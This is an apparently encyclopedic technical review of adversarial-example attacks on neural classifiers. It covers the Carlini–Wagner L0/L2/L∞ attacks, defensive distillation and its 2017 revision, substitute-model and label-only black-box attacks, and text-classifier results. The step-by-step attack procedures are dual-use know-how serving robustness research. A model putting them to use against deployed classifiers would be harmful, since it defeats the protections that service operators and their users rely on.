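| 0.03 | 0.15 (fails) | 0.11 (fails) |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.13 (fails) |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
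| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

With cross-entropy, only c = 0.08 gives the right answer. A smaller value fails, and a value of 10 changes the pixel by more than three times as much as necessary. The right value depends on how far the original class leads and how strongly the pixels affect that lead, so it differs from image to image, and no fixed c works well for cross-entropy. Searching for c separately for each image reduces the problem.

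Another reason, according to Carlini and Wagner, is that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one (the correlation was above 0.9). The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at the start, so c has to be enormous for the optimizer to make any progress there. The slope then grows exponentially, and the same c becomes far too large, so the optimizer moves quickly towards the target without keeping the distance small. For f₁, Carlini reports an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. For f₄, the average c was about a million.

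This explanation is right for f₄, which uses the probability itself, but it doesn't fit the usual cross-entropy for a target class, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit is close to −1 at the start. Carlini describes the gradient of f₁ as identical to the target's probability. Apart from its sign, that is the gradient of a different function, log(1 − F_t), which is perhaps what Carlini and Wagner actually ran as f₁. This would also explain why f₁ and f₅ gave different results. The obvious corrections to the two printed formulas differ only by a constant, so they would have the same gradient.

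Even with the margin loss, c matters more in practice than in the one-pixel example. A real image has many pixels, and a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which may not lead to the closest adversarial example. On MNIST, the attack with f₆ rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but changed the image more. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. For 70% of images, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could find with any c, and for 98% it was within 30%.

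### Why larger logits make no difference

Suppose a network's logits are all k times larger than before, with k positive. With κ = 0, the margin loss becomes

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} kZ_i - kZ_t,\; 0\Big) = k \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i - Z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

and the attack minimises

$$D(x, x+\delta) + (ck) \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where f is the loss on the original network. Attacking the enlarged network with a constant c is therefore exactly the same problem as attacking the original with a constant ck. If the best constant for the original network is c*, the best one for the enlarged network is c*/k, and both give the same adversarial image.

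In the one-pixel example, k = 100 turns cat's lead into 200 − 1000δ. The smallest c that works falls from 0.04 to 0.0004, but the tie is still at δ = 0.2. The attacker doesn't need to know the training temperature, or even that the network was distilled, because the search for c adjusts for the scale.

This stops being true when κ is positive, since

$$\max(kM,\, -\kappa) = k \cdot \max(M,\, -\kappa/k)$$

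where M is the difference between the largest other logit and the target's. With κ = 1, the attacker in the example needs δ = 0.3 on the original network but only 0.201 on the enlarged one. The same κ therefore requires much less confidence, relative to the size of the logits, from a network with large logits.

The search also has to cover small enough values of c. If it doesn't, the attack should still succeed, but perhaps with a larger change than necessary.

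L-BFGS failed on distilled networks because the gradient of its loss rounded to zero. Changing the constant c could not fix this, since any constant times zero is still zero. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS worked on these networks once they gave it their own objective, so the failure came from the loss rather than the optimization routine.

The algebra applies only when one network's logits are an exact multiple of another's. It therefore shows that the size of a distilled network's logits does not protect it from these attacks, but other effects of its training still could.

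### The L2 attack step by step

The L2 attack combines the margin loss with a way of keeping the pixels in range. For one image and one target class, it works as follows:

1. Replace each pixel with a new variable w, defined by x'ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1). The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes.
2. Pick a value of c and minimise the expression below with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 steps.

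$$\big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x\big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

3. If the result belongs to the target class, try a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one. Use binary search to narrow down the value, and keep the closest successful image.
4. Start again from random points near the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example so far. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, and different starting points make this less likely.
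5. Round every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store.

The rounding in step 5 matters because the L2 attack may move a pixel by less than one level, so rounding can undo the attack. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects it. When rounding undoes the L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel at a time until the attack succeeds again, and they report that this never failed. All their success rates are for rounded images.

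Carlini and Wagner also tried two other ways of keeping pixels in range. The first takes an ordinary step and then cuts any pixel outside the range back to 0 or 1. This interferes with optimizers such as Adam that carry momentum over from earlier steps. The second lets the variables go out of range and cuts them back only when computing f. A variable can then get stuck far above 1, where small changes to it no longer affect f.

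The tanh substitution avoids both problems, but w would be infinite for pixels that are exactly black or white. Carlini changes the factor of ½ very slightly to prevent this. The choice of method made little difference to the results. For f₆ and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

The choice of optimizer mattered even less. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam all found equally good adversarial examples, though Adam was nearly ten times faster according to the first version of the paper. The random restarts helped somewhat more, reducing the average distance by 12% in that version's tests.

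### The L0 attack

L0 counts changed pixels, and gradient descent can't minimise a count. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds as much to the count as changing it from black to white, so shrinking a change doesn't lower the count until the pixel is back at its original value.

JSMA handles this by starting with no changed pixels and adding them greedily. Carlini and Wagner work in the opposite direction. They start with every pixel available and rule pixels out one at a time:

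1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still available.
2. For each of those pixels, multiply the change δᵢ by the gradient gᵢ of the loss at the new image. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to the attack.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last image that worked.

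Suppose the L2 attack changes pixel A by 0.5, where the gradient is −0.2, and pixel B by 0.1, where the gradient is −6. A contributes about 0.1 and B about 0.6, so the attack freezes A, although A changed five times as much. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

The paper's formula for this step picks the pixel with the smallest signed value of gᵢδᵢ. Read literally, that would freeze the most useful pixel, because a useful change lowers the loss and has a negative product. Carlini and Wagner's accompanying explanation shows that they meant to freeze the least useful pixel.

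Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels works better than adding them because an attacker can tell from a complete adversarial example which pixels are unnecessary, while JSMA starts by selecting pixels that may not turn out to be useful. The L0 attack is greedy like JSMA, since it never unfreezes a pixel, but it freezes the pixels that matter least first.

Running the L2 attack from scratch in every round would be very slow, so each round starts from the previous round's solution. The search for c is also simpler here. It starts at a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles c until the attack succeeds or c exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. This wide range accommodates networks with unusually large logits.

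### The L∞ attack

L∞ causes a different problem, because its gradient depends only on the pixel that has changed most. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the distance term penalizes only the first. The second can then change by more than 0.5 before the distance term penalizes it, at which point the first is no longer penalized. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent went back and forth like this and made hardly any progress.

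They replaced the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ (tau):

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i (\delta_i - \tau)^+$$

This penalizes all the large changes at once. As printed, the penalty covers only pixels that get brighter, so δᵢ presumably stands for the size of the change in either direction.

The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer find one. Reaching 0.16, the average distance for MNIST, takes about 17 reductions, and reaching 0.013, the average for CIFAR-10, takes about 41. The search for c works as in the L0 attack.

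### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner ran the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three attacks reached the target class every time, even with the hardest target for each image. The table gives the average distances for each dataset.

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels), MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
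| L0 (pixels), CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels, while the better version of JSMA changed 45. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the L2 attack on the easiest target. DeepFool needed L2 changes 1.6 times as large on MNIST and 5 times as large on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had therefore made even undefended networks look more robust than they were.

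The improvement in L∞ was much smaller. An iterative version of FGSM also reached every target, at an average distance of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10 for random targets. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, it found slightly closer examples than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, at 0.0078. The paper's claim that its attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks for every distance and dataset is therefore a little too strong.

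Carlini and Wagner also attacked Inception v3, a network that sorts 299 × 299-pixel ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The L0 attack made the network output a randomly chosen class by changing 410 pixels on average, less than 0.5% of the image, compared with about 2% on MNIST. JSMA couldn't run because checking every pair of pixels would have taken around 2³⁶ operations per step.

In L∞, untargeted attacks changed ImageNet photographs by an average of 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. Carlini and Wagner write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label. Their targeted attacks needed larger changes, averaging 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest ones, so the claim holds for some targets but probably not all. A change of two or three levels would still be almost impossible to see.

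Carlini and Wagner also started with a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. When Papernot and colleagues had done this with JSMA, some of the resulting images looked recognisably like the target digit. None of the images from the stronger attacks did, so the network didn't need a recognisable digit to assign the target label.

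### Computing cost

These attacks require a lot of computation because they search over c. Trying 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, while FGSM takes one. Many of those steps are unnecessary, since 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps.

Carlini and Wagner do not give exact times because they had optimized some of the programs much more than others. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were roughly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative FGSM. Their L0 attack was about 2 to 10 times slower than their own fast version of JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is no obstacle to making a single adversarial example, but it is a bigger problem when testing thousands of images or generating new examples throughout training.

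Later software often uses shorter searches. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a library for testing networks, defaults to 5 values of c and 1,000 steps, a fortieth of the full attack's work. If each trial halves c, five trials lower it by a factor of only 16, but distillation at T = 100 can make the logits more than 80 times larger. The shorter search may then return a larger distance than the full attack would, making the network look more robust than it is.

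## Results of direct and transferred attacks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, with the architecture from the original proposal, and attacked them under the L0, L2 and L∞ distance metrics. All three attacks reached the target class on every image, even when the target was the hardest one to reach. The older attacks, run without modification, failed.

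Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful however much it changes the image, and any network will give a different answer if the attacker can replace the whole image. A 100% success rate is therefore less significant than it seems, and the important result is how large the changes had to be.

### Distances on distilled networks

The table compares the average distances for randomly chosen targets.

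| Distance and dataset | Not distilled | Distilled at T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels), MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 (pixels), CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". They say their L0 and L2 attacks did slightly worse on distilled networks than on ordinary ones, and their L∞ attack did about equally well. This fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances nearly doubled. With the hardest target for each image, the L∞ distance doubled from 0.019 to 0.038.

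The changes to CIFAR-10 images were still tiny. The L∞ distance of 0.023 for the distilled network is about six brightness levels out of 255, compared with about three for the ordinary network. So it is reasonable to say that distillation has "almost no value" for stopping an attacker, but too strong to say that it has almost no effect.

For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's paper gives an average L∞ distance of 0.0092 without distillation and 0.002 with it. The second number, which would mean that distillation made the network much weaker, is almost certainly a misprint. Carlini and Wagner round their images to whole brightness levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The network already misclassifies about a fifth of the test images, which need no change, but even with those counted as zero, the average couldn't fall below about 0.003.

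The L0 results are the easiest to compare with the defense's original claims because both count changed inputs. In the original evaluation, which used JSMA with the easiest target for each image, distillation at T = 20 raised the average number of changed pixels on MNIST from about 12 to about 108, a reported increase of 790%. With the easiest target, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to change 8.5 pixels on an ordinary network and 10 on one distilled at T = 100, an increase of 18%. The hardest targets took 36 pixels on average, far below the original limit of 112.

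### Distance and temperature

JSMA's falling success rate at higher temperatures could mean either that the adversarial examples were farther away or that JSMA had become worse at finding them. To find out which, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran both JSMA and their L2 attack on them. JSMA's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose, but the average distance found by the L2 attack, with random targets, had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The adversarial examples stayed about as close at every temperature, so JSMA must have been getting worse at finding them.

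JSMA counts changed pixels, while the other attack measures L2 distance. The number of pixels required is unlikely to rise while the L2 distance stays the same, because in the earlier results the L0 attack needed only three more pixels at T = 100 than on an ordinary network.

If distance doesn't depend on temperature, the high temperature probably didn't cause the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST. The increase could come from training on soft labels or from chance differences between two training runs. But a correlation coefficient mainly detects a steady trend, so it could miss a small rise at low temperatures that then levels off.

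Carlini and Wagner did this test only on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 had the larger increases. Yujia Liu and colleagues provide some of the missing CIFAR-10 evidence in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*. Their white-box attack minimises the same logit margin loss but replaces the distance term with a limit of ε brightness levels on the change to each pixel. They tested it on networks distilled at twelve temperatures from 1 to 100.

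The attack reached every target on the undistilled network once ε was 7. It needed an ε of about 10 on the distilled networks, and this was enough across a large range of temperatures. These values are limits that work for every image rather than average distances, but the result again suggests that distillation increases the distance modestly and that the increase doesn't keep growing with temperature.

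### Transferring high-confidence examples

If distillation works only by hiding gradients, adversarial examples made on an ordinary network should still fool the distilled one.

However, the closest adversarial examples transfer poorly. In the earlier one-pixel example, brightening the pixel by δ reduced cat's lead over dog to 2 − 10δ, and an attack with κ = 0 stopped at the tie, δ = 0.2. Suppose a second network has a slightly different boundary, with a cat lead of 2.5 − 10δ. At δ = 0.2, it still classifies the image as a cat. With κ = 1, the attack continues until dog leads by 1 on the first network, at δ = 0.3, where both networks classify the image as a dog.

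Carlini and Wagner first tested this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100%. At κ = 20, the first network assigns the target class a probability at least 485 million times that of any other class.

They then repeated the experiment with a distilled second network. The examples transferred again, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, so the distilled network was somewhat harder to fool this way. It's difficult to tell how much harder, because the paper gives no distances for the transferred images. Doubling κ doesn't double the change to an image, since the attack must first erase the original class's lead, which takes the same amount of change at either κ.

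Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, repeated the transfer test and got a lower rate. Their own attack, EAD, adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

With β = 0, the EAD objective is the same as the Carlini–Wagner objective. A positive β favours changes to fewer pixels, because the optimizer restores the original value of any pixel that has changed by less than β. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks directly on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and both produced the intended misclassification every time at the temperatures tested.

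The transfer test used examples made on an undefended MNIST network to attack one distilled at T = 100. The Carlini–Wagner examples succeeded at most 88% of the time, at κ = 40, while the EAD examples reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. Making κ too large reduced the success rate of both attacks because the optimizer sometimes failed to find an image that met the required confidence margin.

This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues saw 88% where Carlini and Wagner saw 100%. Chen and colleagues used a shorter search, with 9 values of c and 1,000 steps for each, and an attack that fails on the first network produces no example to transfer. They attribute EAD's advantage to the way it shrinks small changes, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that step.

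### A substitute trained from labels

Carlini and Wagner made their transferred examples on a network trained with real MNIST images. Papernot and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave the attacker much less. Their attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or training data, and can only submit images and see which label comes back. The attack works as follows:

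1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and ask the target network to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one with the formula below, and ask the target to label the new images too.
4. Add them to the set, retrain the substitute, and repeat steps 3 and 4. After six rounds, 100 images have become 6,400.
5. Run FGSM on the substitute and submit the altered images to the target.

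The new images in step 3 come from

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x}\right)$$

where F is the substitute's softmax output, k is the label the target gave to x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. This spends the attacker's queries on directions in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the substitute learns where the target's boundaries are. Random noise didn't work for this purpose. Substitutes trained on noisy images failed to learn.

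The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. In a test on MetaMind, a commercial service that trained networks for its customers, the researchers' substitute classified only 81.20% of MNIST test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images made on the substitute with ε = 0.3. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the images made on it.

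The commercial services didn't offer defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues distilled their own MNIST networks, at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. At all three temperatures, FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network but succeeded when run on a substitute model and transferred. They plot the success rates as curves for different values of ε and don't state exact percentages.

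The saturated softmax doesn't protect against this attack, because the attack uses only the target's labels. The experiment shows that the distilled networks had adversarial examples that direct FGSM missed. It doesn't show how close the nearest ones are to the original images, because FGSM needs large changes on MNIST.

### What successful and failed transfer prove

*Extending Defensive Distillation*, the 2017 revision by Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defense's proposers, treats strong transfer from another network as a sign of gradient masking. Transfer is informative, but adversarial examples also transfer to undefended networks, whose gradients aren't masked. The sign of masking is therefore the difference between the success rates of the transferred and direct attacks.

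An attacker with full access to a network can do everything that an attacker without access can, including training a substitute network. If an attack transferred from a substitute succeeds where a direct attack fails, there must be adversarial examples that the direct attack failed to find.

Papernot and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a defense that adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. They trained two MNIST networks on FGSM examples with different perturbation sizes, then attacked each network directly and through a substitute. The table shows the share of altered images that fooled the defended network.

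| ε in training | ε in attack | Made on the defended network | Made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

Against the network trained with ε = 0.15, the attacker without access to its internals did much better than the attacker with access, which suggests gradient masking.

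Testing a network only with transferred images can overestimate its robustness. At an attack size of 0.4, the network trained with ε = 0.3 misclassified only 10.30% of the substitute's images, but the direct attack succeeded almost three times as often.

Transfer can fail simply because the attacker chose unsuitable examples. Chen and colleagues also tried iterative FGSM in their transfer test, and fewer than 2% of its images fooled the distilled network. For each image, they had used the smallest ε that fooled the undefended network, so the images had probably only just crossed that network's decision boundary. The distilled network would have seemed to block transfer almost completely if they had tried only this attack.

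Defenders can also train a network to resist transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues proposed adding adversarial examples made on several other networks to the training data. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that this worked against nearly every attack in a 2017 competition. A network trained this way may resist transferred examples but still be vulnerable to others. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask defenders to test the defended network directly and to show that high-confidence examples don't transfer to it.

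### Transfer between temperatures

Besides the white-box attack, Liu and colleagues tried attacking distilled networks through their output probabilities. They put log F in place of the logits in the margin loss, which in principle changes nothing:

$$\log F_i - \log F_j = \left(Z_i - \log \sum_k e^{Z_k}\right) - \left(Z_j - \log \sum_k e^{Z_k}\right) = Z_i - Z_j$$

A distilled network's small probabilities often round to zero, which makes the loss infinite. Liu and colleagues added a small constant to every probability to prevent this. They also added fresh random noise to the image at every step of the optimization. At T = 5, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without the noise and over 85% of the time with it.

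They say noise helps each image get past an "iron wall," their term for the boundary around it. A simpler explanation is that the added constant leaves the loss flat wherever a probability has rounded to zero, and that the noise sometimes moves the image to where the probability is large enough to provide a gradient.

The attack was much less effective at higher temperatures, so the researchers made adversarial examples on the network distilled at T = 5 and tested them on the other networks.

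| Network used to make the examples | Success at T = 5 | Success at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled at T = 5 | 86.6% | 78.8% |
| Distilled at T = 100 | 26.6% | 26.6% |

Examples made on the T = 5 network fooled the T = 100 network about three times as often as examples made on the T = 100 network itself. The high temperature kept the direct attack from finding most of the network's adversarial examples but did not remove them. The success rates also depend much more on which network the examples were made on than on which network Liu and colleagues tested them on, so an example that worked at one temperature usually worked at the other.

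These percentages are all close to multiples of 1/90, so the experiment may have used only about 90 attempts per pair of networks. The drop from 86.6% to 78.8% would then represent seven attempts. The difference between 26.6% and 78.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues present this as the first black-box attack on distilled networks, but the substitute attack came earlier and needed less information. Their attack uses the Adam optimizer, which needs a gradient, and they don't describe how an outsider would estimate one from probabilities. They concede that transferring from a low-temperature network isn't strictly black-box, since attackers usually have no such network. They suggest a company might offer several versions of a model at different temperatures, or replace an old version with one distilled at a higher temperature. An attacker could then prepare examples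 on the weaker version.

### Attacks that use only the label

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack to work without gradients or a substitute model. It starts with an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original. At each step, it tries a small random move that keeps the distance to the original about the same. If the label is still wrong, it tries a small move towards the original. It keeps only moves that leave the label wrong.

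The attack adjusts the size of its random moves as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of the moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the attack makes its moves smaller. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original.

A later label-only attack, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), estimates the gradient's direction from the labels. Its evaluation included a distilled network made with Carlini and Wagner's code, and distillation had little effect on how many queries the attack needed.

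Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and report the median squared change per input number. Converted to ordinary L2 distances, their untargeted results are:

| Dataset | Not distilled | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.68 | 1.81 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 52% |

The Boundary Attack shows the same pattern as the direct attacks, with a small increase in average distance on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. Vanishing gradients and the size of the logits can't explain this pattern, because the attack uses neither gradients nor logits. The CIFAR-10 increase therefore probably reflects a difference in where the two networks' class boundaries lie. Distillation may have caused that difference, or it may have arisen because the networks were trained separately. Training several networks of each kind from different random starting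 weights and comparing their average distances would help show which explanation is right.

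## Revised versions and later use of defensive distillation

By early 2017, attackers could get past defensive distillation by transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute model, as Papernot and colleagues had done, or by running an optimization attack that avoids the saturated softmax. In May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged both failures and proposed a new version of the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation*.

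### How the 2017 version works

The 2017 version trains and runs both networks at T = 1 instead of a high temperature, which removes the step that had saturated the softmax. The distilled network still learns from labels that the first network helped produce, but these labels now record the first network's uncertainty about each image.

To measure this, Papernot and McDaniel use dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to prevent overfitting. Here it stays on while the first network processes each training image N times. Different units are missing each time, so the logits vary, and their total variance serves as the measure of uncertainty:

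$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_j \big(z_j^m(x) - \bar{z}_j(x)\big)^2$$

Here $z_j^m(x)$ is the logit for class j on pass m, and $\bar{z}_j(x)$ is its average over all the passes.

The distilled network has one more output than the first, an "outlier" class for inputs that don't resemble the training data. Each training image gets a new label:

$$k_j(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the correct class} \\ \alpha\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_{\max} & \text{for the outlier class} \\ 0 & \text{for every other class} \end{cases}$$

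σ_max is the largest uncertainty of any training image, and α controls how much the uncertainty counts. Papernot and McDaniel used α = 0.9. An image with a quarter of the maximum uncertainty then gets 0.775 for its correct class and 0.225 for the outlier class. The most uncertain image gets 0.1 and 0.9, so the network learns to reject it, along with any other image above about 56% of the maximum. Because the labels depend on σ_max, a single very odd training image could make all the others look certain.

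These labels contain much less information than the soft labels of 2016, because the first network passes on just one number per image. If it is unsure about a 7 that looks like a 1, the label assigns all the uncertainty to the outlier class and none to "1". The labels therefore no longer record the similarities between classes, which Papernot and colleagues had thought important.

Papernot and McDaniel also added a penalty to the training loss to counter the small changes that optimization attacks find. The penalty uses the gap between the correct digit's logit and the largest other logit, and is presumably meant to widen that gap up to a limit κ, which they set to 40. However, with κ = 40, the formula as printed has the same value for every correctly classified image, so minimizing it wouldn't widen the gap.

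If their code did what the formula was probably meant to do, it would bring back some of the saturation that the new version was designed to avoid. At T = 1, training towards a lead of 40 means pushing the runner-up digit's probability down to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method only on MNIST, using a small convolutional network that they trained for 10 passes through the data. They set N to 20 because further passes with dropout brought no clear benefit. The distilled network classified 97.28% of the test digits correctly and assigned fewer than 1% to the outlier class. The same architecture without the defense reached 98.41%, so the defense lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, whereas the original method at T = 20 had lowered it by less than half a point.

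They counted an attack as a failure if the network either gave the altered image its original label or put it in the outlier class. Against an undefended network, the fast gradient method (the family of attacks that includes FGSM) succeeded 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack (called AdaDelta in the paper) 96.0%.

The defended network handled a large share of the fast gradient and JSMA examples with an L2 size below 4. Papernot and McDaniel plot these rates without giving exact percentages. The optimization attack could still evade the defense with κ between 2 and 2.5, where κ is apparently the attack's confidence setting rather than the limit in the training penalty.

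An L2 change of 4 is large for MNIST, equal to turning 16 pixels from black to white, but this figure comes from two fairly weak attacks. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack had succeeded for every randomly chosen target class with an average change of about 2, with or without the original defense. If the same kind of attack succeeds only in a narrow range of κ, the search for adversarial examples most likely stopped too early.

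### The check for gradient masking

Papernot and McDaniel then used transferred attacks to test for gradient masking. They trained substitute networks with the same architecture and data as the target, some undefended and some with the new defense, and ran the same three attacks on them. The transferred examples fooled the defended network about as often as examples made on it directly. The two concluded that the new version is less likely to suffer from masking. This improves on the original method, which had blocked direct FGSM but not transferred FGSM.

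The outlier class makes the direct fast gradient results hard to interpret, though. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.8 for the correct digit, 0.2 for the outlier class, and almost nothing for the other digits. The gradient of the loss on the correct class is then approximately

$$0.2\,\big(\nabla_x Z_{\text{outlier}} - \nabla_x Z_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

so an untargeted attack pushes the image towards the outlier class, where it counts as caught. An attacker would aim for one of the wrong digits instead. Papernot and McDaniel did choose real digits as targets for JSMA and the optimization attack, but they describe no such choice for the fast gradient method. The undefended substitutes have no outlier class, so attacks on them had to aim at real digits, and the similar results there count in the defense's favour.

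Results with κ around 2 can't rule out stronger transferred attacks that use high-confidence examples. Carlini and Wagner needed κ = 40 before every example transferred to the original distilled network, and Papernot and McDaniel themselves observe that optimization examples with κ around 2 transfer less well between architectures.

Papernot and McDaniel call their evaluation preliminary. It doesn't include CIFAR-10, where the original defense had a larger effect on the distances, and it doesn't test the outlier class and the margin penalty separately. Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the 2017 version, but this is weak evidence of robustness because few researchers seem to have tried to break it.

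### A test on text classifiers

Soll, Hinz and colleagues tried distillation on two text classifiers in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). One sorted news articles into four categories, and the other labeled Amazon film reviews as good or bad. They distilled both at temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

Attacks on images don't carry over directly to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Soll and colleagues used an attack that ranks the words by their loss gradients and works through them in that order. It deletes adverbs, and for other words it inserts or substitutes a word from a list of synonyms, common typos, and words found in only one class of the training texts. In one example, adding the word "Yukos" to a report on Olympic basketball changed the network's classification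 from Sports to World.

The table gives the range over the four temperatures for the distilled networks.

| | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, not distilled | 75.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy, distilled | 72.8–74.4% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success, not distilled | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Attack success, distilled | 97.2–98.1% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average changes, not distilled | 3.52 | 14.76 |
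| Average changes, distilled | 3.94–4.47 | 17.31–19.29 |

Distillation hardly reduced the attack's success, and it lowered the review classifier's accuracy by between 6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adversarial texts made on an undistilled network also transferred almost as well to distilled networks as to a retrained undistilled one. For news articles, the transfer rates were 32–34% to the distilled networks and 36.9% to the retrained one.

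Soll and colleagues did not adapt the attack to large logits, and they argue that they didn't need to. An image attack adds the gradient to the input, but this attack uses the gradient only to decide which words to try first. If distillation shrinks every gradient by the same factor, the order stays the same. Even if the gradients round to zero and the order becomes arbitrary, the attack can still try the words one after another.

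However, Soll and colleagues' networks may not have had large logits. Papernot and colleagues trained the teacher at a high temperature, but Soll and colleagues write that they trained theirs "as usual" and raised the temperature only to compute the soft labels. If the teacher's logits are Z, those labels are softmax(Z/T). A distilled network trained at the same temperature reproduces them with logits of Z, which are of ordinary size. Hinton and colleagues used this procedure to compress networks, and there is no reason to expect it to make the softmax saturate when the temperature returns to 1.

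Soll and colleagues gave one-hot labels 10% of the weight in their training loss, which could have enlarged the logits somewhat. If both parts of the loss used T = 40, then with four classes a gap of 5 between the teacher's logits would become a gap of about 19 in the student's. That is still far too small for any probability to round to zero. They don't report the size of the logits or gradients, so their result may show only that ordinary distillation doesn't protect text classifiers.

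### Recent uses in medicine and wireless networks

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, applied defensive distillation to photographs of skin lesions. They used five classes from a public collection of over 33,000 images and a ResNet-50 network. They report that it reduced the success of attacks by 38% but helped less against PGD and other iterative attacks. Adversarial training reduced attack success by 58% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12%.

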